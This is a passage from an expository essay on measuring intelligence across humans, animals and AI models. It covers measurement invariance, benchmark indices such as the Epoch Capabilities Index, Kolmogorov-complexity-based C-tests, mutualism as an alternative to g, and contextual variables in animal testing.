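The method can miss an advantage that machines have on every item. If every item has λ = 1 and machines get one extra point on each because their training data contained similar questions, their scores will look exactly as if they had no such advantage but one more unit of ξ. In general, adding c × λ to the constant of every item for one group has the same effect on the scores as adding c to the ξ of everyone in that group. An analyst can therefore detect items that behave differently from the rest, but a test can pass at all four levels and still overstate every machine's ξ.

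Ruling this out would require another kind of evidence. AI researchers are better placed to get it than psychologists, who cannot give a sample of adults the same upbringing. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers can control what a model learns from, or train all the models further on the test's task so that every model has practiced it.

### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Researchers who compare questionnaire answers across countries have long used these checks, and many find the strict level too demanding because real questionnaires seldom reach it. Wu, Li and Zumbo nevertheless call it a necessary condition for comparing a construct between countries. If questionnaires rarely meet it between two human populations, it is hard to imagine an intelligence test meeting it between people and language models, and requiring validation would in effect ban such comparisons.

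Meredith made this demand out of fairness to individuals. Suppose a test has α = 0 and λ = 1 in two groups, and an employer hires everyone who scores at least 2. Applicants with ξ = 0 get in only by luck. If the noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, then 2.3 per cent of these applicants pass in the first group and 15.9 per cent in the second. Equally able applicants are thus about seven times as likely to be hired if they belong to the second group. Meredith therefore thought strict invariance essential for people who use tests to make decisions. He was more lenient towards scientists, because he thought they could learn something from a weaker level of invariance, or even from a failure of invariance, if a theory explained the pattern.

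So the level of invariance needed depends on what the tester wants to claim. Scalar invariance is enough to compare the average ability of two groups, since extra noise in one group only widens the margin of error. Some psychometricians relax the condition further and accept partial invariance, in which a few items that work alike in both groups anchor a common scale while the others keep separate values for each group. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) treat full or partial invariance as the basis for a common scale when comparing mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

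Under partial invariance, the tester still has to choose the anchors, which are the items assumed to work the same way for both groups. Suppose machines beat people by two points on each item in the first half of a test and equal them on each item in the second half, and every loading is 1. If the tester uses the second half as anchors, machines are exactly as able as people, and the first half unfairly favours them. If the tester uses the first half, machines are two units more able, and the second half puts them at a disadvantage. Both accounts fit the scores equally well. With a translated questionnaire, a bilingual reader can often identify the item that changed its meaning. Making the same judgement about a language model would require knowing a good deal about how it arrives at its answers.

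The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that these checks penalise the constructs on which groups differ most. When a group is close to the top of a scale, its scores hardly vary, so its correlations and loadings shrink, and the analyst reports a failure of invariance although the items may be good. Meredith had described a similar effect. If scores follow an S-shaped curve and the groups come from different parts of it, the analyst fits straight lines of different slopes and finds only configural invariance. On the curve from item response theory with a = 1, the slope is 0.25 where ability equals difficulty and about 0.045 where ability is three units higher, so the same item would seem to have less than a fifth of the loading in a group at the higher point. A set of models for which arithmetic is very easy could fail the check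 for this reason alone.

Analysts can deal with part of this by fitting the curve and adding harder items. Welzel and his colleagues would go further and judge a construct by whether it correlates as expected with other differences between the groups. Bart Meuleman and other defenders of invariance replied that such correlations prove little unless the scores are already comparable. For machines their reply seems largely right, because most of the available outside measures are other benchmarks, and relying on those would repeat IntelliBench's mistake. Meredith himself called invariance an idealisation that nobody can finally establish in practice, but he thought it enormously useful.

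### No norm group of machines

All of these checks need a sample from each group. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that no one can draw such a sample for machines, because a machine can show any behaviour that a program can compute. It could behave like a person, like a rat or in a way no one has seen before.

Their clearest example is a machine programmed to fail the easy items and pass the hard ones. If 40 of 50 ordinary machines pass item A and only 10 pass item B, then B is harder. If we add 50 of these contrary machines, of which 10 pass A and 40 pass B, half of all the machines pass each item, so the items are equally hard. With more contrary machines, A would be the harder item.

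The general factor depends on the sample in the same way. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If three tests have the same spread and every pair correlates at r, where r is zero or more, the first component carries a share of

(1 + 2r)/3

of the total variance. At r = 0.6 that is 2.2/3, or 73 per cent, and most analysts would speak of a general factor. At r = 0 it is 33 per cent, which is no more than each test carries alone.

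Whether a general factor appears in scores on the same three tests depends on which machines take them. Small and large versions of one language model would probably give high correlations, because the large ones tend to do better at everything. Programs whose builders had set the three skills independently would give correlations of zero. If every program divided a fixed budget among the skills, so that a gain on one test always meant losses on the others, the correlations would be -0.5 and the sum of the three scores would not vary. A tester therefore can't apply Spearman's rule that any test will do if it correlates with *g* until somebody has chosen the machines.

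One can answer that psychologists norm their tests on the people who exist, not on all possible people. A tester could likewise calibrate on the machines that people actually make, and say so, since hardly anybody builds a contrary machine except to make a point. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede part of this. They accept customised tests for a particular series or architecture of machine, and insist on a universal test only where the tester knows nothing about the subject. But existing machines may not form a population in any useful sense. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubted in 2012 that they did, partly because the machines in use were changing so quickly.

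### Calibrating on the models that exist

Few machines could then take a wide range of tests. Today there are thousands of language models, and some researchers have analysed the scores of thousands at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one prominent attempt to put many of them on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presented the method behind it. The difficulty was that most models had been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, 6,802 scores were possible, but only 1,324 were available.

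They used the curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(-a(C - D)))

C is the AI model's capability, which takes the place of a person's ability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope. All three are unknown at the start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* counts models as more capable if they "score well on difficult benchmarks", and benchmarks as more difficult if capable models cannot score highly on them.

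The method solves for capability and difficulty together, as with simultaneous equations, so it is not circular. Let every slope be 1 and let the first benchmark have difficulty 0. Model P scores 50 per cent on it, so its capability is also 0. Model Q scores 73 per cent, which the formula turns into a capability of 1. Q also scores 27 per cent on a second benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 2. Model R has taken only the second benchmark and scores 50 per cent, which gives it a capability of 2. This puts P and R two units apart on the same scale, although they took no benchmark in common. Real scores do not fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that minimised the squared errors, with a slight penalty on extreme values.

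According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index has since switched to Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives the number of models with a score as 264. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at separating models whose capability is near its difficulty, and less useful for models far from it.

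There is some evidence that the resulting capability figure is meaningful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. Ho and colleagues also compared it with time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability figure accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks with enough data. Cronbach and Meehl would have recognised this relationship as part of a network of laws, in this case about machines.

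But the estimated capabilities also rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. The index may largely reflect how much computing the developers paid for, as Sühr and colleagues suspected of benchmarks in general. They warn against defining machine intelligence that way, because readers would still understand "intelligence" in its human sense.

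### Shared data, ancestry and designers

Some of what remains arbitrary in the index does no harm. The zero and the unit can be chosen freely, as on any scale from item response theory. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions, to 0, and Epoch AI now sets the scores of the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 130 and 150. These choices don't affect the ranking, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warmer.

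The choice of benchmarks matters more. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit, although no model had answered a new question. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows that scores depend on which benchmarks are selected, since a model can have an index of 160 on mathematics benchmarks and 155 overall. The mix of questions within a benchmark matters too. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, and Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence.

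The effective sample size is also much smaller than the number of models, because many of them are variants of a few originals. For estimating an average, n subjects in families of size m, with a correlation of ρ inside each family, give about as much information as n/(1 + (m - 1)ρ) independent subjects. If 4,500 models came from 30 originals, with 150 in each family and a correlation of 0.9 inside it, they would be equivalent to about 33 independent models. These family sizes are invented, but any realistic figures would greatly reduce the effective sample size.

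A stability check may not reveal the problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. This is good evidence that the estimates don't depend heavily on any single model, but weak evidence about models of a different type, because the 11 remaining models may have learned from much the same text as the one left out.

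Correlations between AI models' benchmark scores also depend on developers' choices, an influence with no close parallel in people. Developers know the popular benchmarks and want to do well on all of them, so the scores may rise together partly because the same companies are trying to improve them all. If developers decided to specialise, the correlations would fall and the general factor would weaken, even if no one had learned anything new about the nature of machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, and that the index will then overestimate some models.

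Differences between developers may even appear as a separate factor. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of almost the same data by Greg Burnham, who found a second component that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because this profile is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Meredith had warned that a factor analysis of a mixed population can produce factors that reflect only differences between the groups in it. When he combined men's and women's results on twelve cognitive tests, he got a fourth factor that made no sense unless one knew it represented sex. An analyst who did not know which company had built each model could easily mistake Claudiness for a basic dimension of machine ability.

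A developer can still learn a lot from a scale for machines about whether this year's models are ahead of last year's, as long as the new models resemble the old ones. But the scale can't be used to compare different kinds of mind. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into four skills because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single index can produce both orderings. Even if researchers calibrated one test on people and another on models, and validated both thoroughly, they couldn't match a capability of 2 on one scale to a value on the other unless some items worked the same way for people and models. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that testers should derive item difficulties and loadings from theory, without relying on any population.

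## The case for starting from a mathematical definition

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered the hard case of a subject about which the tester knows nothing. Suppose engineers find a computer of unknown origin that reacts when they press its keys. To interpret its score on any test, they need to know what the items measure and how hard each one is. A psychologist learns both from the answers of a norm group, but nobody can choose a norm group for this computer, because nobody knows which other subjects resemble it. The engineers must therefore settle both before the computer answers anything.

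The argument is weaker for subjects that people know well. Researchers can at least try to calibrate a test on existing language models. But scales calibrated separately on people and on models have no common unit. A definition that mentions no population would provide one, which is a reason to want it even where samples exist. Such a definition could lead to a universal test, one that is valid for any human, animal or machine, even if the tester knows nothing about the subject beforehand. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe include extraterrestrials among the possible subjects.

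### What the definition has to provide

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe listed six requirements for such a measurement. They admitted that perhaps nothing could meet all six, and thought most existing tests met none.

The test must not favour any kind of subject, or a tester may mistake a poor fit between the subject and the equipment for a lack of intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and relied on a speech-generating device and on assistants who could follow his facial cues. A conventional intelligence test would have put him at a severe disadvantage, but everyone knew from his work that he was intelligent. A tester has no such record for an unknown subject.

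Every concept in the measurement, such as task, action, score and time, also needs an exact meaning. Psychologists who study animals usually devise separate tests for each species, which makes it hard to tell whether two species have faced the same problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe every task as an environment, which receives the subject's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee gets a banana if it presses the matching button out of three. A chimpanzee that has worked this out gets a banana every round, while one that presses at random gets one every three rounds on average. The bananas replace instructions, which a chimpanzee couldn't understand. A tester could give a computer program the same environment and reward it with points.

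A precise measurement could still be trivial, such as the number of digits a subject can repeat. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore also require it to capture the most general notion of intelligence, which they propose is success across many different environments. No proof can show that this is the right notion. Critics of earlier definitions of this type objected that intelligence is not all about finding patterns, since some people whom everyone considers intelligent excel only at other things. Defenders replied that finding patterns also takes memory to store the observations and deduction to check a guess against them.

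Two of the requirements concern the range of subjects. The test should work for systems that nobody has built yet, so that people can compare one generation of machines with the next. IQ fails here because publishers reset the average to 100 with each new norm group. The test should also work at any level of ability and any speed. The WAIS-IV stops at 160, and many psychometric tests have a time limit that suits people. A program that runs a million times faster than a brain could do a million times as much work before the limit, while a very slow subject might still be taking in the first question. If a subject hasn't answered after a minute, a tester who doesn't know its speed can't tell whether it is unable to solve the item or needs an hour.

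The last requirement is that the tester should be able to stop at any moment and still have a score, and that the score should become more precise the longer the test runs. For a subject that passes half the items at some level of difficulty, the standard error of that proportion is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of items, so it is 0.1 after 25 items and 0.05 after 100. A test with a fixed list of 25 items can't get below 0.1, however much time the tester has.

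Two more conditions follow from the argument about unknown subjects. The difficulty of an item must be intrinsic, depending only on the item. If it depended on how many subjects pass, a batch of machines that fail easy items and pass hard ones could reverse the order of difficulty. Testers must also be able to compute the difficulty in a reasonable time, because otherwise they could not place items on the scale.

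### Why a definition is not yet a test

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines a measure of intelligence for any machine. It is roughly a weighted average of how well the machine does in every environment that a computer could run. Nobody could give this as a test, because there are infinitely many environments. A tester can use only a sample and needs a rule for drawing it. Some environments give the same rewards whatever the machine does, and others may give no reward for thousands of moves.

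Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore wanted to use only environments that discriminate between good and bad subjects, react immediately, and are balanced in the score a subject can expect. Without balance, the average would be hard to interpret. If random presses earn a third of the possible reward in one environment and nine-tenths in another, a subject may have a high average only because it was given more environments of the second type.

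Another difficulty is that the weights in Legg and Hutter's average depend on the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment, which nobody can calculate in general. In a table matching earlier definitions to tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe put a question mark beside universal intelligence. An older and narrower definition, which deals only with continuing a series, did have a test.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's *Kt*

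The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of symbols x and a computer U, the definition is

K_U(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

where l(p) is the length of program p in bits and U(p) is the output of p on U. The string 1010101010101010 has a short description, "write 10 eight times". A string of a million digits with the same pattern needs a program that is hardly longer, because only the number of repetitions changes. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Complexity in this sense measures how little pattern there is.

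The value depends on U, the reference machine. For any two universal computers, the complexities they assign to a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This difference often matters little for long strings, but the constant can be very large. Delahaye and Zenil (2008) point out in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that one can always construct a machine that reverses which of two strings is more complex. Anyone who wants a single scale for all minds has to deal with this dependence on the machine.

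The more immediate problem for a tester is that K is uncomputable. To be certain that a 50-bit program is the shortest one that prints a string, the tester must rule out every shorter program. The obvious way is to run them all and see what they print. But some will still be running after a year and might yet print the string, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop. The tester can find shorter programs, but in general can't prove that none is shorter still.

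The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version that includes running time:

Kt_U(x) = min { l(p) + log time(U, p, x) : U(p) = x }

The logarithm is to base 2, and time is measured in computation steps rather than seconds, so that a string's complexity doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. Doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one more bit of program. If a 20-bit program produces a string in 1,024 steps, its total is 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that produces the same string in 16 steps has a total of 25 + 4 = 29. The second program is therefore better under Kt, even though the first is better under K because it is shorter.

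Including time makes the search finite. Once the tester has a program with a total of 30, another program of 20 bits can beat it only by finishing in fewer than 1,024 steps, and one of 28 bits only by finishing in fewer than four. The tester can therefore cut off every program at a known point without knowing whether it would have stopped. The tester could instead ignore all programs that run longer than some fixed time, but that limit would be arbitrary.

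In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) gives a second reason for using Kt to measure difficulty, based on a search method that Levin also devised. Suppose someone with no hints looks for the rule behind a string by trying every possible program. There are 2^l programs of length l, so trying each of them for t steps takes about 2^l × t steps. The logarithm of this is l + log t, the same sum as in Kt. The Kt of a string is therefore roughly the logarithm of the work it takes to find its rule by blind search, and each additional unit of Kt doubles that work. This makes Kt a plausible measure of difficulty for any subject that has to find the rule for itself.

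### The C-test

In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo used these ideas to construct the C-test. The C stands for comprehension, which he defined as identifying the predominant pattern in a body of evidence. The subject sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to give the next one. Hernández-Orallo (2017) notes in *Intelligence and Algorithmic Information Theory* that this theory yields exercises very much like those in many IQ tests. But a psychologist writes a series for an IQ test and tries it out on people to see how hard it is, whereas a computer generates the series for the C-test and calculates the Kt of each as its difficulty. The tester then picks the same number of series at random for each level of difficulty.

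A series can be used in the test only if one explanation of it is clearly simpler than any other. The series a, b, d would not qualify. If the letters' positions in the alphabet double each time (1, 2, 4), the next letter is h, the eighth. If the gaps between positions grow by one each time, the next letter is g, the seventh. Both rules are simple, so a subject who answers g has understood the series as well as one who answers h, and marking either wrong would be arbitrary.

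The theory of prediction founded by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff shows how large a lead the best explanation needs. It gives an explanation of complexity K a weight of 2^(-K), so an explanation one bit simpler than another is only twice as probable, while one six bits simpler is 64 times as probable. A wide lead also gives some protection against the choice of reference machine, because changing the machine can't overturn a six-bit lead if it shifts complexities by only two or three bits. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say only that this reduces the two problems, without completely solving either. An explanation must also account for every letter.

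Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give three examples of C-test series.

| Series | Next letter | *Kt* |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | 12 |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | 14 |

In the first series, each letter is three places after the one before. The second alternates between two series. Its first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y, x, which go backwards through the alphabet, wrapping around from a to z. The letters between them are a, c, e, which go forward two places at a time. The next letter belongs to the forward series, so it is g. A solver has to notice both series and keep track of them. By the reasoning about blind search, finding this rule takes 2³ = 8 times as much work as finding the first.

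The third series follows a simple rule only from its third letter. From there it consists of two blocks of four letters, b, d, b, c and c, e, c, d, and the second is the first moved one letter along the alphabet. Under this rule the next block must begin with d, which is the published answer. The opening c, a doesn't fit, because the block before b, d, b, c would end in a, b. If the series had a second b after the first, it would read c, a, b, then b, d, b, c, then c, e, c, d. Every letter would then fit the rule, and the answer would still be d. A letter has probably been left out, although Hernández-Orallo printed the same ten letters again in 2015. The value of 14 presumably belongs to the regular version, because a program for the printed one would need extra instructions for the irregular start.

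The score adds up the results over all levels of difficulty:

I(π) = Σ_h h^e · (1/N) Σ_i Hit(π, x_(i,h))

Here π is the subject, h runs over the difficulties, and N is the number of series at each difficulty. Hit is 1 if the subject continues the series x_(i,h) correctly and 0 if not, so the inner sum divided by N is the share of series at difficulty h that the subject gets right. The exponent e sets how much extra weight harder series get. Solving all the series of difficulty 14 is worth the same as solving all those of difficulty 7 when e = 0, and twice as much when e = 1. The formula doesn't use other subjects' results, so a subject's score doesn't change when others take the test. When people took the test, they got fewer series right as the complexity rose.

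Researchers still use the theory to make tests. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues introduce what they call a "human-agnostic" metric for current AI models, based on compression and prediction. The C-test covers only part of what Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to measure, because the subject's answers don't affect what it sees next, so it never has to plan, explore or recover from a mistake.

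### Complicated tasks with simple solutions

In the C-test, the program that generates a series is both the task and the solution. To continue a, d, g, j, a solver needs the rule that produced it, so the task and the solution have the same complexity. This is no longer true once the subject can act. Suppose a 10,000-bit program, rather than chance, decides where the ball appears in the chimpanzee's task. The environment is now very complex, but the chimpanzee can still get every banana by pressing the button that matches the ball's cell.

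Hernández-Orallo concluded that the difficulty of a task depends on the complexity of its solution. He defined the difficulty h of a task μ as the length of the shortest program that does well enough on it:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 - ε }

L(π) is the length of a program π that chooses the actions, E[R(π, μ)] is its expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a tolerance. If ε is 0.1, a program that gets nine bananas in ten rounds has solved the chimpanzee's task. Without a tolerance, only a perfect program would count as a solution. But if ε were 0.7, the threshold would be 0.3, and pressing buttons at random would count as a solution because it earns a third of the bananas.

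The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. Difficulty is lowest for a task that gives a high reward whatever the subject does, and infinite for one that always gives a low reward. The formula also limits how difficult a task each subject can solve. A subject whose whole program is 80 bits long can't solve a task of difficulty above 80, because any task it solves has its program as an 80-bit solution and therefore has a difficulty of at most 80. This limit disappears when difficulty includes the logarithm of the running time, as in Kt, because a very short program may solve a very hard task by running for an enormous number of steps.

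*Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) redefines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps it takes to find the simplest acceptable solution. This is closer to what people mean when they call a problem hard, because a short solution may still take a long time to find.

### Is complexity the same as difficulty?

Most English speakers can easily continue the series m, t, w, t, f, s, because these are the initials of the days of the week. To a solver who knows no English, the letters follow no rule, and storing all seven initials one by one takes about 33 bits, at 4.7 bits each. For many people this series is surely easier than a, a, z, c, y, e, x, though by its complexity it should be much harder.

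The C-test would never include the days of the week, since without English no continuation is clearly the simplest. But prior knowledge also affects the series it does include. Someone who has practised on items that alternate between two series will look for two series straight away, and may solve the item of complexity 12 faster than an unpractised person solves an easier one. Even a, d, g, j is simple only for a solver who knows the order of the alphabet. If the unit of Kt is the bit, as in the definition, its complexity of 9 is about the size of one typed character, and no program that short could produce the series in an ordinary programming language. The reference machine must have had suitable operations built in, presumably including a step from one letter to the next. An extraterrestrial who had never seen our alphabet would find the series much harder than we would expect from a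 complexity of 9.

The theory can represent knowledge through conditional complexity, K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can also use y. If y includes the English names of the days, the sequence m, t, w, t, f, s, s becomes very simple. A tester could then calculate the difficulty of every item for a subject that knows y. But the tester would have to know what the subject knows, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a definition for subjects about which the tester has no information.

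One alternative is to build a particular kind of solver into the measure. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* observes that patterns are subjective and defines a version of Kolmogorov complexity relative to a model of a human problem solver. A computer program based on this version attempts the number series from an IQ test. Such a measure may well predict better than Kt what people find hard, but it is no longer meant to be the same for every kind of mind.

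Memory is another reason why the order of difficulty may vary. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, while a computer can easily track ten interleaved series. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, considers adding memory to the measure and decides that it is usually unnecessary, because a program always takes at least as many steps as it uses units of memory. The number of steps therefore limits how much memory a solution can use, but it doesn't determine how much the solution needs. Two rules can each take 1,000 steps, one with two stored letters and the other with fifty, and a person would find the second far harder.

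So Kt does not give the difficulty of an item for every subject. A defender can answer that it was never supposed to. A 50-kilogram stone is easy for a crane to lift and impossible for a toddler, but weight is useful because it doesn't depend on who is lifting. Similarly, Kt measures the work an item requires from a solver that starts with only the reference machine. A tester can then plot the share of items a subject passes at each level of complexity. This reverses item response theory by drawing a curve for each subject instead of each item. A contrary machine's curve would rise instead of falling, but the items would stay in the same places on the scale.

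This is a good defence of the scale, but testers still need to interpret the score carefully. A subject that solves a complex series from prior knowledge has not shown great powers of induction, just as a toddler who moves the stone with a lever has not shown great strength. Testers can use a computer to generate unlimited new series, which prevents subjects from memorising the answers but not from knowing the type of series in advance.

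For subjects that know too little, Hernández-Orallo suggested giving the series one at a time and following each guess with the correct answer, a reward or a penalty. An extraterrestrial could then learn the order of the alphabet during the test. But its early mistakes would lower its score, and the tester could not easily tell whether it made them because it was slow to find patterns or because it was still learning the alphabet.

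## The case against a single measure for all minds

A single scale for people, goldfish and computers assumes that all of them have more or less of the same thing. Sceptics have made three independent arguments against this assumption. Some psychologists argue that *g*, the main evidence for general intelligence in people, describes a population and may not correspond to anything inside a person. Researchers who test animals have found it very hard to tell whether an animal failed because it lacks intelligence or because the test was badly designed. And a mathematical theorem implies that no problem-solving method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

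### Differences between people

In 2004 the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that *g* is a mental mechanism that evolved to deal with unfamiliar problems, such as a fire started by lightning. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, replied that he had mistaken a source of differences between people for a part of the mind. Psychologists introduced *g* to explain the correlations among people's test scores, not how a person solves a problem. Even Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, wrote that psychologists could in theory study intelligence in a single person, but could never have discovered *g* that way.

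Borsboom and Dolan ask us to imagine that nobody could weigh babies. If birth weight affected later health, athletic ability and chances of survival, researchers could infer differences in birth weight from the correlations among these outcomes, just as psychologists infer differences in *g* from test scores. The researchers would be right that one variable lay behind the correlations, but it would be a mistake to look for an organ that controls birth weight, because many processes determine how much a baby weighs.

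A variable that explains differences between people can also have a value in each person. Birth weight is an example, since a baby weighs 3.4 kilograms whether or not any other baby exists. This leaves room for a single measure of intelligence. Whether *g* resembles birth weight in this respect depends on what produces the correlations between test scores, which may have no common cause.

### Abilities that help each other grow

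Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, start from an analogy with lakes. Suppose a survey finds that lakes with good water tend to have more kinds of plants and animals. Factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but biologists could explain the correlations by how the parts of an ecosystem support one another, without concluding that some lakes contain more of a mysterious lake energy. The same could be true of a child's mind. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn help the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

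This explanation is called mutualism, and its equation comes from population biology:

dx_i/dt = a_i·x_i·(1 - x_i/K_i) + a_i·Σ_(j≠i) M_ij·x_j·x_i/K_i

Here x_i is the level of ability i, a_i is how fast it grows, and K_i is the level it would reach without help, which depends on factors such as the brain tissue available for it. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. With the first term alone, the ability grows fast at first and levels off at K_i. The second term adds the help from the other abilities.

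Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew the limit on each ability (K) independently, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for another. When they set every M, the strength with which one ability helps another grow, to zero, the final abilities were uncorrelated. When they set every M to 0.05, the correlations were close to .5, and a model with a single general factor fitted the scores well. They got nearly the same pattern by setting every M back to zero and giving the limits a correlation of .5, as a common cause would.

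Some algebra shows where the correlations come from. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen abilities. Solving the sixteen equations together gives

x_i = (K_i + 0.2·T)/1.05

where T is the sum of the person's sixteen limits. Since T contributes equally to all sixteen abilities, someone with a high T tends to be good at everything. If each K has a variance of 1, the quantities K_i + 0.2·T have a variance of 2.04 and a covariance of 1.04, so the correlation is 1.04/2.04, or .51.

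T is a general quantity of a sort, but it is only a sum. One person may have a high T because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they have no weak spot. These three could have the same *g* without any particular resource in common. Van der Maas and colleagues don't object to using *g* as a summary for making predictions, as long as nobody takes it for a single process or capacity.

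In a mind that does not develop this way, the correlations may be missing. If a programmer writes a chess program and a translation program separately and then joins them, neither helps the other improve, and every M is zero. If abilities help each other only within groups, the model produces several independent factors and no *g*. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) asks whether *g* should appear in machines, and whether reaction time should go with intelligence in machines as it does in people. Mutualism gives no reason to expect either until someone has studied how the machine acquired its abilities.

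Mutualism is still only one possible explanation of *g*, and correlations between adults' scores can't show whether it is right, because in some cases *g* factor theory predicts exactly the same correlations. Children's scores are more informative. If abilities start out uncorrelated and become linked as they develop, the general factor should grow stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged two and a half to ninety. The general factor grew slightly stronger up to about the age of ten, but much or all of the gain seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests. This is only weak evidence against mutualism, because in simulations by van der Maas and colleagues the correlations appear very early in development, perhaps before the age at which the study began. They think the best refutation of mutualism would be a single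 variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. Researchers had tried reaction time, nerve signal speed and the brain's use of glucose, among others, without finding one.

Proponents of a mathematical definition can reply that it never relied on *g*. Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages performance over environments, has a value for a single machine, however its abilities developed. So this argument is a much stronger objection to giving human tests to machines than to defining a formal measure.

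If abilities are uncorrelated across a new kind of mind, we lose the main reason to expect a formal measure of intelligence to be useful. When sixteen abilities have equal spread and correlations of .51, a person's total accounts for 54 per cent of the variance in each ability, but this falls to 6 per cent when the correlations are zero. The total would still be well defined for such minds, but it would be almost useless for predicting what any of them could do.

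### Failure and its causes

Suppose a rat and a pigeon try the same maze and only the rat learns it. The pigeon may be less intelligent, or it may be less hungry, have trouble seeing the walls, or be badly built for running down corridors. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, calls these other influences contextual variables, a term he took from the psychologist M. E. Bitterman. Testers can't remove these influences by making conditions equal, because it makes no sense to ask whether a pigeon is exactly as hungry as a rat.

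Bitterman's remedy was systematic variation, in which the tester repeats the experiment at many levels of food deprivation. If pigeons fail at every level while rats succeed over a wide range, hunger does not explain the difference. The tester then varies the size of the reward, the lighting and so on in the same way, until a difference in intelligence is the only plausible explanation left.

Experiments on goldfish show how easily a tester can stop testing too soon. In a 1942 experiment, rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16. They became slower than rats that had received 16 all along, as if disappointed. When goldfish went from 40 worms to 4, they kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman concluded that fish, unlike rats, do not form expectations. He later found that goldfish do learn which colours and lines appear together, an ability his theory had ruled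 out. The disappointment effect is also inconsistent in rats. They don't show it in a runway when a strong sugar solution becomes a weak one, and rats less than four weeks old show it clearly with milk but hardly at all with pellets.

Pigeons had a similar history. In 1981 they did much worse than rats in a maze with several arms, where the animal has to remember which arms it has already emptied of food. Four years later, other researchers made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier rats.

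Systematic variation is slow, and Macphail reports that researchers have rarely used it. Testing five levels of each of four variables requires 625 combinations, and testers can't vary something nobody has thought of. Thomas points out in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* that Macphail would accept a difference between species only after consistent reports of failure, but failures are hard to publish, usually because contextual variables could explain them.

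After reviewing the experiments, Macphail concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He recommended assuming that there is none, and attributed human superiority to language. Later reviewers disagree to varying extents. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) accepts that these animals do not differ in kind, but argues that they differ in degree, mainly in how much a tester has to allow for contextual variables. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* uses recent work on birds to argue that intelligence does vary between species.

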